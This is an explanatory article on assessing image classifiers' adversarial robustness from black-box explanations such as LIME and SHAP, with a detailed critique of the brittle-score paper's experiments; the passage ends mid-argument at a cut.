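# Using explanations of black-box models to assess their robustness without weights or gradients

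## What are robustness, black-box access and an explanation?

Explanation-based robustness assessment estimates how easily an attacker could make a machine-learning model fail, without carrying out the attack. The evaluator computes explanations of the model's answers, which are numbers that estimate how much each part of an input influenced the output, and looks for a pattern in them that correlates with robustness. Standard robustness tests need the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its gradients (how fast the output changes as each input value changes), but the owners of many commercial models let outsiders only send queries. Some explanations can be computed from queries alone. In *Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness*, Vora and Samala (2022) turned one such method into the brittle-score, a robustness score for image classifiers. Most of the direct evidence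 so far concerns image classifiers.

### Robustness and threat models

A classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel an altered copy that looks identical to a person. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes such changes within a stated limit. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the change in the model's answer would not show a lack of robustness.

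Every claim of robustness therefore rests on a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal might be to cause any wrong answer or a particular one, such as "harmless" for a malicious program. The attacker may know everything about the model, nothing, or something in between. Capabilities are usually defined by a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. Carlini and colleagues argue that without such assumptions, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

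The usual measures of how much an image has changed are norms of the differences between its original and altered pixel values. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute difference. If an attacker changes one value by 3 and another by 4, the ℓ1 norm is 7, the ℓ2 norm is 5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 4. A common cap of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker alter every value in the image by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale.

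With a norm and a cap ε in hand, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every allowed change. In practice evaluators report it under a specified attack. The minimal perturbation belongs to a single input: it is the smallest change, in the chosen norm, that changes the model's answer. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tie the two together. Writing δ*(x) for the smallest change that makes the model wrong on input x, the ideal robust accuracy over a dataset D is

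$$\rho^{\star}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{I}\left[\,\|\delta^{\star}(x)\|_p > \varepsilon\,\right],$$

where the indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose five images have minimal ℓ2 perturbations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. At a cap of 0.5 the robust accuracy is 40%, and at a cap of 1.0 it is 20%. Two models' curves can cross as ε grows, so the better model at one cap may be the worse one at another. This happens a lot. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Scionis and colleagues moved the ℓ2 cap away from its customary value and saw 17 defended models shift by at least five places in the ranking.

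Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network. Evaluators run attacks instead, but a failed attack proves little because a better one might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack to tighten this bound. AutoAttack is a fixed sequence of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Three use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search limited to 5,000 queries. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy below the originally reported figure in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. Croce and Hein propose it, probably rightly, as the minimum test for any new defence.

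*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It fixes the caps on perturbation size in advance (for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2). It excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making the model much harder to fool. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 robust models on the leaderboard across four combinations of dataset and norm. Their developers used adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs perturbed to make it fail. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of untouched images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The ordinary network that Vora and Samala use as their baseline gets 0.0% under attack on the same benchmark.

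The discussion so far concerns worst-case failures, which an attacker searches for. Random testing is a poor substitute for that search. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Ordinary noise involves no attacker, so RobustBench keeps separate rankings for common image corruptions, scored by plain accuracy averaged over corruption types and severities.

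A shift in the data differs from these failures because the new inputs come from a different source and may lie far from anything in the training set. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier of newsgroup posts that had 94% accuracy on held-out data but relied on the word "Posting", an artifact of how the data was collected that would not help it classify posts from elsewhere. A statistic that tracks one of these kinds of failure does not necessarily track the others.

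### What the evaluator can see

An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but cannot see the model's weights, gradients or internal activations (the intermediate values a network computes between input and output). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this level of access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

Authors disagree about whether black-box access includes predicted probabilities. Carlini and colleagues treat predicted probabilities and bare labels as two degrees of black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) instead put sampling probabilities under "grey-box" access, between black-box and full access. This difference in terminology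 can mislead, because a method that needs probabilities is "black-box" under the first definition but not the second. It is safer to state what the evaluator receives.

An evaluator with the fullest access has the model's weights and gradients. With less access, the evaluator gets only a probability for every class, such as 0.90 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative", or only the predicted label. Many interfaces to language models return just text, although *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that some providers can also return scores or log-probabilities for the top-ranked tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds its text), with a cut-off that varies by provider. The number of queries may also be limited, and every method below requires them.

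### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

An attribution is an explanation that gives each part of an input a number for its influence on the output. Casper and colleagues observe that, with black-box access, the only way to get these numbers is to modify the input and see how the output changes. Attribution methods differ in which modifications they make and how they calculate each part's influence from the resulting changes.

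Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. The evaluator queries the model with the full input, removes one part, queries again and records the drop in the model's output. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, but only 0.30 without the word "superb". The importance of "superb" is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. The evaluator puts the word back and repeats the process for each of the other words, so a 50-word review takes 51 queries. In an image, the parts are patches, and the evaluator removes a patch by covering it, for instance with grey.

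Removing parts one at a time can miss their joint effect. Suppose a second review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and its full text scores 0.90. Removing either word alone lowers the score to 0.85, but removing both lowers it to 0.30. Occlusion therefore assigns 0.05 to each word, although together they account for 0.60.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many parts at a time and fits a simple model to the results:

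1. Write the input as a row of ones, one for each word or, in an image, for each patch of similar pixels.
2. Switch a random selection of the ones to zero, rebuild the reduced input (delete those words, grey out those patches) and query the model. Do this many times over.
3. Give each sample z a weight for its closeness to the original x, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly remote samples lose influence.
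4. Fit a linear model g to the answers f(z) by minimising $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, where z′ is the row of ones and zeros for that sample, and allow at most K parts a non-zero weight.

The weights of g are the explanation. A large positive weight marks a part whose presence pushes the model towards the class being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in one timing test, so LIME is expensive for anyone who pays by the query. A single explanation for an image network took them around ten minutes on a laptop. LIME's results also depend on chance and on the evaluator's choices. Its inventors judged it fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that its explanations have several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

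Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who produced it together. In SHAP, the players are the parts of the input and the payoff is the prediction. For any set of parts, the evaluator estimates the expected prediction when only those parts are known. A part's SHAP value is how much adding it raises this estimate, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added one at a time.

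In the review with two near-synonyms, suppose a deleted word counts as unknown. Adding "superb" first raises the prediction from 0.30 to 0.85, a gain of 0.55. Adding it second raises the prediction by 0.05. The average gain, 0.30, is the SHAP value of "superb", and the same calculation gives 0.30 for "wonderful". The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between the prediction with neither word and the prediction with both. Exact SHAP values always add up in this way. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) describes them as the steps that lead from the average prediction to the actual one. With the original form of LIME, the values are not guaranteed to add up to this difference.

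Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, since the number of combinations doubles with every added part. Evaluators therefore use an approximation, Kernel SHAP, which follows LIME's procedure but weights the samples differently. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already shown that Shapley values fit LIME's scheme when the weights are right. Kernel SHAP works on any model but treats the parts of the input as independent of each other, which words in a sentence are not. Faster versions exist for particular kinds of model, but they need access to the model's internals. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists DeepSHAP for neural networks and TreeSHAP for decision trees among them.

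| What the evaluator receives | Attribution methods it permits |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Gradient-based attributions, DeepSHAP or TreeSHAP, and everything below |
| Class probabilities | Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP |
| Labels only | The same three, with each answer coded as 1 or 0 |
| Text only | The same three, after the evaluator has turned the text into a number |

Labels are enough in principle, because LIME accepts a yes-or-no answer in place of a probability, but they can lose a lot of detail. In the first review, removing "superb" flips the label, so the word gets an importance of 1. In the second, removing either synonym leaves the label unchanged, so both get 0. If the model returns only text, the evaluator could ask the same question repeatedly and use the share of "positive" answers as a probability, though this takes many more queries. A language model can also explain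 its own answer, but that explanation is another output and doesn't measure how the answer depends on the input.

### From an attribution to a robustness signal

An explanation statistic is one number computed from many attributions. The proposals use three properties of an attribution, each with several rival formulas: its size, its concentration and its stability. Say four words in a review have attributions of 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and −0.05. Their size, measured as the average absolute value, is 0.20. Their concentration, measured as the top word's share of the total absolute value, is 75%. The evaluator then corrects a typing error in the review, and the attributions become 0.20, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.15. The size is still 0.20, but the top word's share has fallen to 50% and the absolute changes in the four attributions add up to 0.90, so the explanation is unstable.

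Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the literature in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Their own definition of "robustness" is the stability of an explanation when the input changes slightly. This is a property of the attribution, and a model could still change its answer when its attributions barely change.

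A statistic can also be used to score a whole model or to warn about a single input. To score a model, we average the statistic over many inputs and compare the result with another model's, as Vora and Samala do. The natural check on this score is robust accuracy. For a warning about a single input, the check is that input's minimal perturbation, or whether an attack on it succeeds. A statistic that works for scoring models won't necessarily work for warning about inputs, because the averages can differ clearly between two models even when the individual values within each model are mostly noise.

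A robustness signal also doesn't have to be a good explanation. An explanation is faithful if it captures how the model really arrives at its output, and Casper and colleagues regard black-box explanation methods as often unreliable in this respect. A robustness signal must instead rise and fall with robustness under a stated threat model. LIME weights might correctly describe what happens when whole patches of an image turn grey, yet carry no information about what happens when every pixel changes by up to 8/255. Conversely, if fragile models happened to produce larger weights for some incidental reason, those weights would rank models usefully while explaining their decisions badly. The ranking could fail, however, if someone built a model for which that reason didn't hold.

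## How has an explanation been turned into a robustness score?

The brittle-score is the most direct attempt so far to measure a model's robustness from its explanations. Vora and Samala, two researchers at Stanford, posted the proposal in 2022 and presented it the next year at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They wanted a number that developers could put on a model card, the short document that reports a model's performance and risks, even if nobody outside the company can see the weights.

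The brittle-score is meant to avoid three problems with measuring robust accuracy. Most attacks need the model's weights. The evaluator also needs correct labels for the test inputs, and may not have them. Finally, attacks are slow, because finding each adversarial example takes several steps of gradient ascent. The brittle-score uses no attacks and needs only a model that answers queries and a set of unlabelled inputs.

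Square Attack finds adversarial inputs using only queries to a model, so Vora and Samala somewhat overstate the difficulty when they write that such inputs are hard to find for black-box models. They check their score against robust accuracies measured with four attacks, one of which is Square Attack.

### The formula and the hypothesis

For a model M and a set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the score is

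$$\text{brittle-score}(M) = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\|\mathrm{LIME}(M(x_i))\right\|_1 .$$

Here $\mathrm{LIME}(M(x_i))$ is the list of LIME weights for one input and $d$ is the length of that list, so the score is the average absolute weight. Suppose the evaluator explains two images of four patches each, and the weights are 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and −0.05 for the first image and 0.30, −0.10, 0 and 0 for the second. The absolute values add up to 0.80 and 0.40, so the score is 1.20 / (2 × 4) = 0.15.

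Vora and Samala hypothesize that one model has a higher robust accuracy than another if and only if it has a lower brittle-score. As stated, this can't be true for every threat model, because robust accuracy depends on a norm and a cap, and the formula for the score contains neither. Two models can swap places in robust accuracy as the cap changes, and when they do, a single ordering by brittle-score must be wrong at some cap. Experiments can test the weaker claim that the score usually puts models in the same order as robust accuracy at the customary cap.

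The score also has no natural scale. It can be any positive number, and Vora and Samala warn against comparing scores across datasets. An evaluator who gets 0.5960 for one model therefore learns nothing about its robustness until other models for the same task, with known robustness, have been scored the same way. Public benchmarks supply such models for standard sets of photographs, but there may be none for a company's private classifier of, say, insurance claims.

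### LIME as a substitute for the gradient

The formula is based on the idea that a small change in the input should not change a robust model's output much, so the model's gradient should be small. Vora and Samala can't compute gradients through a black box, so they approximate them with LIME weights. In their description, LIME samples points near the input and fits a linear model with one weight for each input dimension. If the points were close enough to the input, these weights would approach the gradient.

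The usual version of LIME for images takes much bigger steps. It replaces whole patches and gives each patch one weight. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out the values that these weights approach as the number of samples grows. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a coefficient $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results. The weight of a patch J is then

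$$\beta_J = \sum_{u \in J} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u),$$

where $\bar{x}_u$ is the value that LIME puts in place of the pixel. By default this is the average colour of the patch.

The gradient of this model is the list of coefficients, and a patch's weight can be near zero even when its coefficients are large. Take two pixels with coefficients +5 and −5, each 0.1 brighter than its replacement. Their contributions to the patch weight are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. But an attacker who brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by 0.03 each raises the output by 0.3. If a patch has a uniform colour, LIME replaces it with itself, so its weight is zero whatever the coefficients are. Garreau and Mardaoui make the same point about non-linear models, where a patch that matters to the prediction can get a weight near zero because its replacement looks almost the same. This is probably not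 rare, since LIME builds its patches out of similar pixels.

Some evidence also supports the substitution. In experiments with smooth models, Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME weights resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's difference from its baseline value. LIME weights therefore carry information about gradients, but they average it over large changes to the image, while an attack limited to 8/255 depends on how the model behaves very close to the original.

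### The experiments

Vora and Samala began with MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They used a two-layer fully connected network and two convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole image), one with three layers and one with five. They trained each architecture twice, once in the ordinary way and once on adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ cap of 8/255, and computed the brittle-score of each trained network on 1,000 unaltered validation images. The adversarially trained network had the lower score in all three pairs.

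This is the best-controlled comparison in the paper because the two networks in each pair share an architecture, but it includes only three pairs. If adversarial training had no effect on the score, all three would still differ in the predicted direction one time in eight.

Vora and Samala also describe the explanations of the robust three-layer network as "sharper", meaning that they had larger areas of zero weight and concentrated on the relevant parts of the digit. They do not quantify sharpness, and the brittle-score measures the size of the weights rather than their concentration.

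For the larger test, Vora and Samala downloaded ready-made networks from RobustBench and copied the robust accuracies from its leaderboard. Croce and colleagues measure these with an ℓ∞ cap of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), and 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. Vora and Samala explained 3,000 images per network on each CIFAR dataset and 100 on ImageNet, with 1,000 LIME samples per image. The table labels each network with the first author of its paper. The last column gives the relative improvement that Vora and Samala report, which is the percentage by which a network's score is below the ordinary network's.

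| Dataset | Network | Robust accuracy (%) | Brittle-score | Reported improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.0 | 0.6028 | 0 |
| | Ding | 41.44 | 0.5984 | 0.74 |
| | Engstrom | 49.25 | 0.5962 | 1.11 |
| | Wu | 56.17 | 0.5960 | 1.14 |
| | Sehwag | 60.27 | 0.5960 | 1.14 |
| | Rebuffi | 66.56 | 0.5956 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 3.95 | 0.6073 | 0 |
| | Rice | 18.95 | 0.6012 | 1.00 |
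| | Rebuffi | 28.5 | 0.5992 | 1.34 |
| | Gowal | 30.03 | 0.5984 | 1.49 |
| | Gowal, extra data | 36.88 | 0.5977 | 1.60 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 0.0 | 0.74341 | 0 |
| | Wong | 26.24 | 0.74314 | 0.036 |
| | Engstrom | 29.22 | 0.74312 | 0.039 |
| | Salman | 38.14 | 0.74309 | 0.043 |

### How much the table shows

The order of the scores is the best evidence for the hypothesis. No network has a higher brittle-score than a less robust network on the same dataset. A perfect order would occur by chance once in 120 times for the five models on CIFAR-100 and once in 24 for the four on ImageNet. The ordinary networks make a perfect order more likely, since they are so much less robust than the rest. Without them, the remaining order would occur by chance once in 60 times on CIFAR-10 (allowing for the tie), once in 24 on CIFAR-100 and once in 6 on ImageNet. The datasets aren't quite independent tests,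 because networks from the same research groups appear on more than one, but luck alone is not a convincing explanation for all three results.

The differences in score are tiny. On CIFAR-10 the score falls by 1.2%, from 0.6028 to 0.5956, while robust accuracy rises from zero to two thirds. On ImageNet the scores vary by only 0.00032, or 0.04%. If LIME weights were a good proxy for the size of the gradient, one would expect a much bigger gap between a network that fails under every attack and one that withstands most of them.

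Most of the fall in the score also comes at the first step, from the ordinary network to the least robust defended one. This step accounts for about 61% of the fall on CIFAR-10, 64% on CIFAR-100 and 84% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 this is roughly what a straight-line relationship would give, since 62% of the rise in robust accuracy comes at the same step. An evaluator seldom needs help telling a defended network from an undefended one. Choosing between two defended networks is harder, and the score is little help with that. Between the Engstrom and Rebuffi networks on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rises by 17 points while the score falls by 0.0006. The Wu and Sehwag networks are four points apart in robust accuracy but have the same score to four decimal places, although the hypothesis requires their scores to differ.

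Vora and Samala observe that the differences between robust models keep shrinking as robustness grows, and infer that the relationship flattens out, but the numbers are more irregular than that. On CIFAR-10 the successive drops in score are 0.0044, 0.0022, 0.0002, 0 and 0.0004. On CIFAR-100 the score falls fastest, per point of robust accuracy, between the Rebuffi and the first Gowal network, near the top of the list. With so few networks, it's hard to determine the curve's shape and impossible to estimate robust accuracy from a score.

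None of the scores has an error bar. This matters most on ImageNet, where the average scores of the Wong and Engstrom networks over 100 images differ by 0.00002. That gap would be twice its standard error only if the difference between the two networks had a standard deviation of at most about 0.0001 across images, and Vora and Samala don't report how much it varied. Their formula for relative improvement, applied to the printed scores, also gives 1.19% for the Rebuffi network on CIFAR-10 instead of the printed 1.22%. This discrepancy amounts to about 0.0002 in the score, as large as the gap between the Engstrom and Wu networks.

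More images would not remove every error, because the score averages absolute values. Suppose a patch has a true weight of zero, and LIME's random sampling gives it +0.02 in one run and −0.02 in another. The estimates average to zero, but their absolute values average 0.02. Noise therefore raises the score by an amount that depends on the model and the number of samples. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's weights converge as samples accumulate, but their guarantee requires a number of samples that grows with the seventh power of the number of patches. They concede that the guarantee is weak when there are many patches, so it does not show that 1,000 samples are enough.

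Even if defended and ordinary networks reliably differed in score, the cause would be unclear. The defended networks differ from the ordinary ones in how their developers trained them, and from each other in depth, width and amount of training data. They also differ in confidence. Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident, and underconfidence alone could shrink LIME weights. The choice of networks adds further uncertainty. When Croce and colleagues described their collection, it held 39 downloadable networks for the ℓ∞ threat model on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 5 on ImageNet. Vora and Samala scored six, five and four, respectively, and do not explain how they chose them.

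### Settings that the paper does not give

Recomputing the scores would require guessing several settings. Vora and Samala do not state whether the model's outputs are probabilities or logits (the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities at its last step). Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability of one class at a time, so the evaluator also has to choose a class. Vora and Samala don't specify which one, though the predicted class would be the natural choice without labels. They also don't state how they cut images into patches, what they put in place of a missing patch, or how wide a kernel they used to weight the samples.

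They may have used the defaults of the LIME software. As Garreau and Mardaoui describe these, an algorithm called quickshift cuts the image into patches of similar colour and position, each missing patch takes on its average colour, and the kernel width is 0.25. LIME fits a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With a kernel width of 0.25, an altered image that has lost half its patches counts about half as much in the fit as the original. At 0.1 it would count about 1% as much, and the weights would describe a much smaller neighbourhood of the image.

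How the software divides an image into patches can change the score even when the model and the image stay the same. Garreau and Mardaoui show this with a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies across p patches, each of them gets a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$. The weights therefore add up to about 1 for a shape inside one patch, 0.75 for a shape across three patches, and 0.5 for a shape across four. The formula then divides by d, which may also change with the segmentation. Comparing two models' scores is still fair if both were computed on the same images with the same patches, but not if two evaluators segmented the images differently.

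The size of the published scores is itself a puzzle if the outputs are probabilities. Garreau and Mardaoui's result for a very wide kernel amounts to this: a patch's weight is the model's average output when the patch is present, minus its average output when the patch is missing. For an output between 0 and 1, the squares of these weights can add up to at most 1, because each weight accounts for a separate part of the output's variance and that variance is at most 1/4. It follows that

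$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} |\beta_j| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

One example image in Garreau and Mardaoui's paper has 72 patches, so its ceiling is about 0.12. The default kernel and sampling noise shift this a little, but not by a factor of five. An average of 0.60 on CIFAR-10 or 0.74 on ImageNet would therefore require typical images to have only one or two patches, which is implausible for ImageNet photographs.

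Logits have no such ceiling, so perhaps Vora and Samala used those. But then it is odd that all the scores on each dataset lie within 2% of each other. LIME weights are proportional to the output, so a network with logits twice as large gets twice the score, and there is no obvious reason why networks with different designs and training should produce logits of almost the same size. Perhaps Vora and Samala rescaled the weights before averaging them, or computed LIME in some other way. Fitting one weight per pixel value, as their description of LIME suggests, would not work with plain regression, since 1,000 samples can't determine weights for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. The raw weights for a handful of images would probably show how they computed the scores.

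### Cost and replication

Computing a brittle-score takes many queries. With 3,000 images and 1,000 samples for each, one CIFAR network needs 3 million. An ImageNet network needs 100,000, but only because Vora and Samala used 100 images. The 15 networks in the table add up to 33.4 million queries, which is manageable for a researcher who can run the networks locally. Through a commercial interface that answers ten queries a second, 3 million queries would take about three and a half days, and at a tenth of a cent each they would cost $3,000. Vora and Samala criticize attacks for requiring a lot of computation, but they don't compare their method's running time with that of an attack or test how few images or samples would give the same ranking.

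As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the brittle-score and no later paper that tests it on other models. The paper mentions no code release, and its workshop record doesn't link to any. The evidence for Vora and Samala's claim that the score is "a great indicator of the robustness of any black-box model" is therefore limited to 21 image classifiers, six of them trained on handwritten digits. The most robust CIFAR-10 network they scored has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, well below the current leader's 75.28%, so the score is untested on the strongest defences.

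A larger test would not be difficult, at least for image classifiers. The networks and their robust accuracies are public, so anyone with a graphics card could score a few dozen more under several segmentations and kernel widths. If the networks kept the same order throughout, the evidence for the hypothesis would be much stronger than it is with 15 networks and one undisclosed set of settings.

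## Why would a robust model have smaller and sparser explanations?

An exact formula connects the size of a linear classifier's weights to its robustness. To extend the formula to a neural network explained with LIME, we have to assume that the network is almost linear within the range of changes the attacker can make, and that LIME's weights track the network's gradient. The first assumption is often reasonable for very small changes, but the second is much less reliable.

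### The linear case

A linear classifier answers "yes" if the weighted sum of its input values, $w \cdot x$, is positive. The distance of this total from zero, $|w \cdot x|$, is the margin. Suppose an attacker may change every value by up to ε. The best attack moves each value by the full ε, in whichever direction pushes the total towards zero. Each change shifts the total by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so together they shift it by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. The answer flips when this shift reaches the margin, so the minimal perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm is

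$$\varepsilon_\infty = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker moves the input straight towards the decision boundary, and the margin is divided by $\|w\|_2$ instead. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker changes only the input value whose weight is largest in magnitude, and the margin is divided by that magnitude.

Two classifiers with weights $w_A = (2,0,0,0)$ and $w_B = (1,1,1,1)$ both have a margin of 2 on the input $x = (1,1,0,0)$, and both weight vectors have an ℓ2 norm of 2.

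| Limit on the attacker | Minimal perturbation for A | Minimal perturbation for B |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 / 2 = 1 | 2 / 4 = 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 2 / 2 = 1 | 2 / 2 = 1 |
| ℓ1 | 2 / 2 = 1 | 2 / 1 = 2 |

A is twice as robust as B in ℓ∞, because an attacker who can change every input value slightly can exploit all four of B's weights at once. In ℓ2 they are equally robust, and in ℓ1 B is twice as robust as A. So no single statistic of the weights can rank these two classifiers correctly under all three threat models. A sparse explanation suggests robustness only if the attacker can make small changes to every input value.

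Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, prove a version of this for averages over a dataset. For a linear classifier, their upper bound on accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack is inversely proportional to $\|w\|_1$, so sparse weights help. They find no such benefit from sparsity for the average ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, which depends on $\|w\|_2$.

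Robustness depends on the margin as much as on the weights. If we multiply all of B's weights by ten, B still gives the same answer to every input and has the same minimal perturbations, but its explanations become ten times larger. A statistic based on explanation size should therefore be divided by the margin, but the brittle-score isn't.

Concentration avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on scale. One measure of it is Hoyer sparsity,

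$$H(w) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|w\|_1/\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1},$$

where d is the number of values. It is 1 for A, which has a single non-zero weight, and 0 for B, whose weights are all equal. If two linear classifiers have the same ℓ2 distance to the boundary at some input, the one with the higher Hoyer sparsity has the larger ℓ∞ distance. But concentration alone can't distinguish a borderline input from a safe one, since it ignores the margin completely.

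In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, but it varies with the input. Guo and colleagues use a known bound for this case. Let m be the predicted class's lead over a rival class, and let L be the largest norm of that lead's gradient within a distance R of the input. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the gradient is measured in the ℓ1 norm, as in the linear case. No change to the input smaller than both m/L and R can make the rival overtake the predicted class. The gradient norm at the input itself may be much smaller than L, so it can't replace L in the bound.

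### Adversarial training concentrates attributions

If robust models tend to have sparse explanations, adversarial training should produce them. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analyse this for one-layer networks, which include logistic regression. Write the label y as +1 or −1 and the loss as $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$, where g is an increasing function. The worst ℓ∞ change of size ε turns the loss into

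$$g(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w\cdot x),$$

so adversarial training penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights, although nobody has added an explicit penalty.

Chalasani and colleagues' main theorem describes the average effect of one training step. They define a feature's strength as the average of its value times the label. If the loss is convex, the features are centred, and the feature is independent of the others once the label is known, then a weight whose sign agrees with the label changes on average by at most a positive factor times (strength − ε), where ε is the perturbation limit in adversarial training. With ε = 0.1 and a strength of 0.04, this bound is negative, so the weight shrinks on average. In ordinary training ε is zero and the same weight may grow. Adversarial training thus removes weakly predictive features and keeps strong ones. The theorem doesn't determine the final weights,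 which the researchers consider much harder to analyse.

In a one-layer network, sparse weights give sparse integrated gradients, because each feature's attribution is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline. Chalasani and colleagues also prove that the largest increase in loss an attacker can cause equals the largest total size of the loss's integrated gradients between the input and any permitted altered copy. For these networks, that maximum is therefore an exact measure of vulnerability. But computing it requires finding the worst altered copy, and that search is the attack an explanation-based score is supposed to avoid.

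Chalasani and colleagues also experimented beyond one-layer networks, training convolutional networks on three image datasets and logistic regressions on two tabular datasets, one of mushrooms and one of spam emails. They measured how concentrated the attributions were by the Gini index, which is 0 if all attributions have the same absolute value and approaches 1 if a single feature accounts for everything. The table gives the average gain over ordinary training in the Gini index of integrated gradients. For comparison, they also trained models in the ordinary way with an explicit ℓ1 penalty on the weights.

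| Dataset | Gain from adversarial training | Gain from ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy lost (adversarial / penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% / 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% / 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% / 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% / 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% / 0.1% |

Adversarial training and the ℓ1 penalty concentrate attributions about equally on tabular data, as the one-layer theory predicts. On images, adversarial training concentrates them much more, so sparse weights inside a deep network don't guarantee sparse attributions. DeepSHAP gave similar results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with gains of 0.06 and 0.08, so the effect isn't specific to integrated gradients. But both attribution methods need access to the model's internals, so a black-box evaluator couldn't repeat these measurements directly.

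Integrated gradients and exact SHAP values both add up to the difference in output between the input and a baseline. Training can make these attributions more concentrated, but it can reduce their total size only by changing that difference or by reducing the cancellation between positive and negative attributions. For both methods, concentration is therefore probably a better candidate for a robustness signal than size.

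### A proof for two-layer networks

A saliency map is a picture of the gradient that shows how strongly the output depends on each pixel. Researchers had noticed that adversarially trained networks have sparser saliency maps than ordinary ones. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for two-layer networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

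The training objective has three terms: the average loss, ε times the variation, and weight decay, which is a standard penalty on large weights. The variation is the furthest the output can move in the wrong direction within a distance ε of a training point, divided by ε and averaged over the training points. When the loss is the absolute error, minimising the first two terms together is the same as adversarial training. With the usual cross-entropy loss, it is a close variant.

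The argument considers what happens as ε shrinks and the amount of data and the number of hidden units grow:

1. Divide the whole objective by ε. Any classifier whose expected loss is above the minimum now has a cost that grows without limit, so only optimal classifiers remain.
2. Over a tiny distance, the output is nearly linear. The variation therefore approaches the ℓ1 norm of the gradient if the attacker's limit is in ℓ∞, for the same reason as in the linear case.
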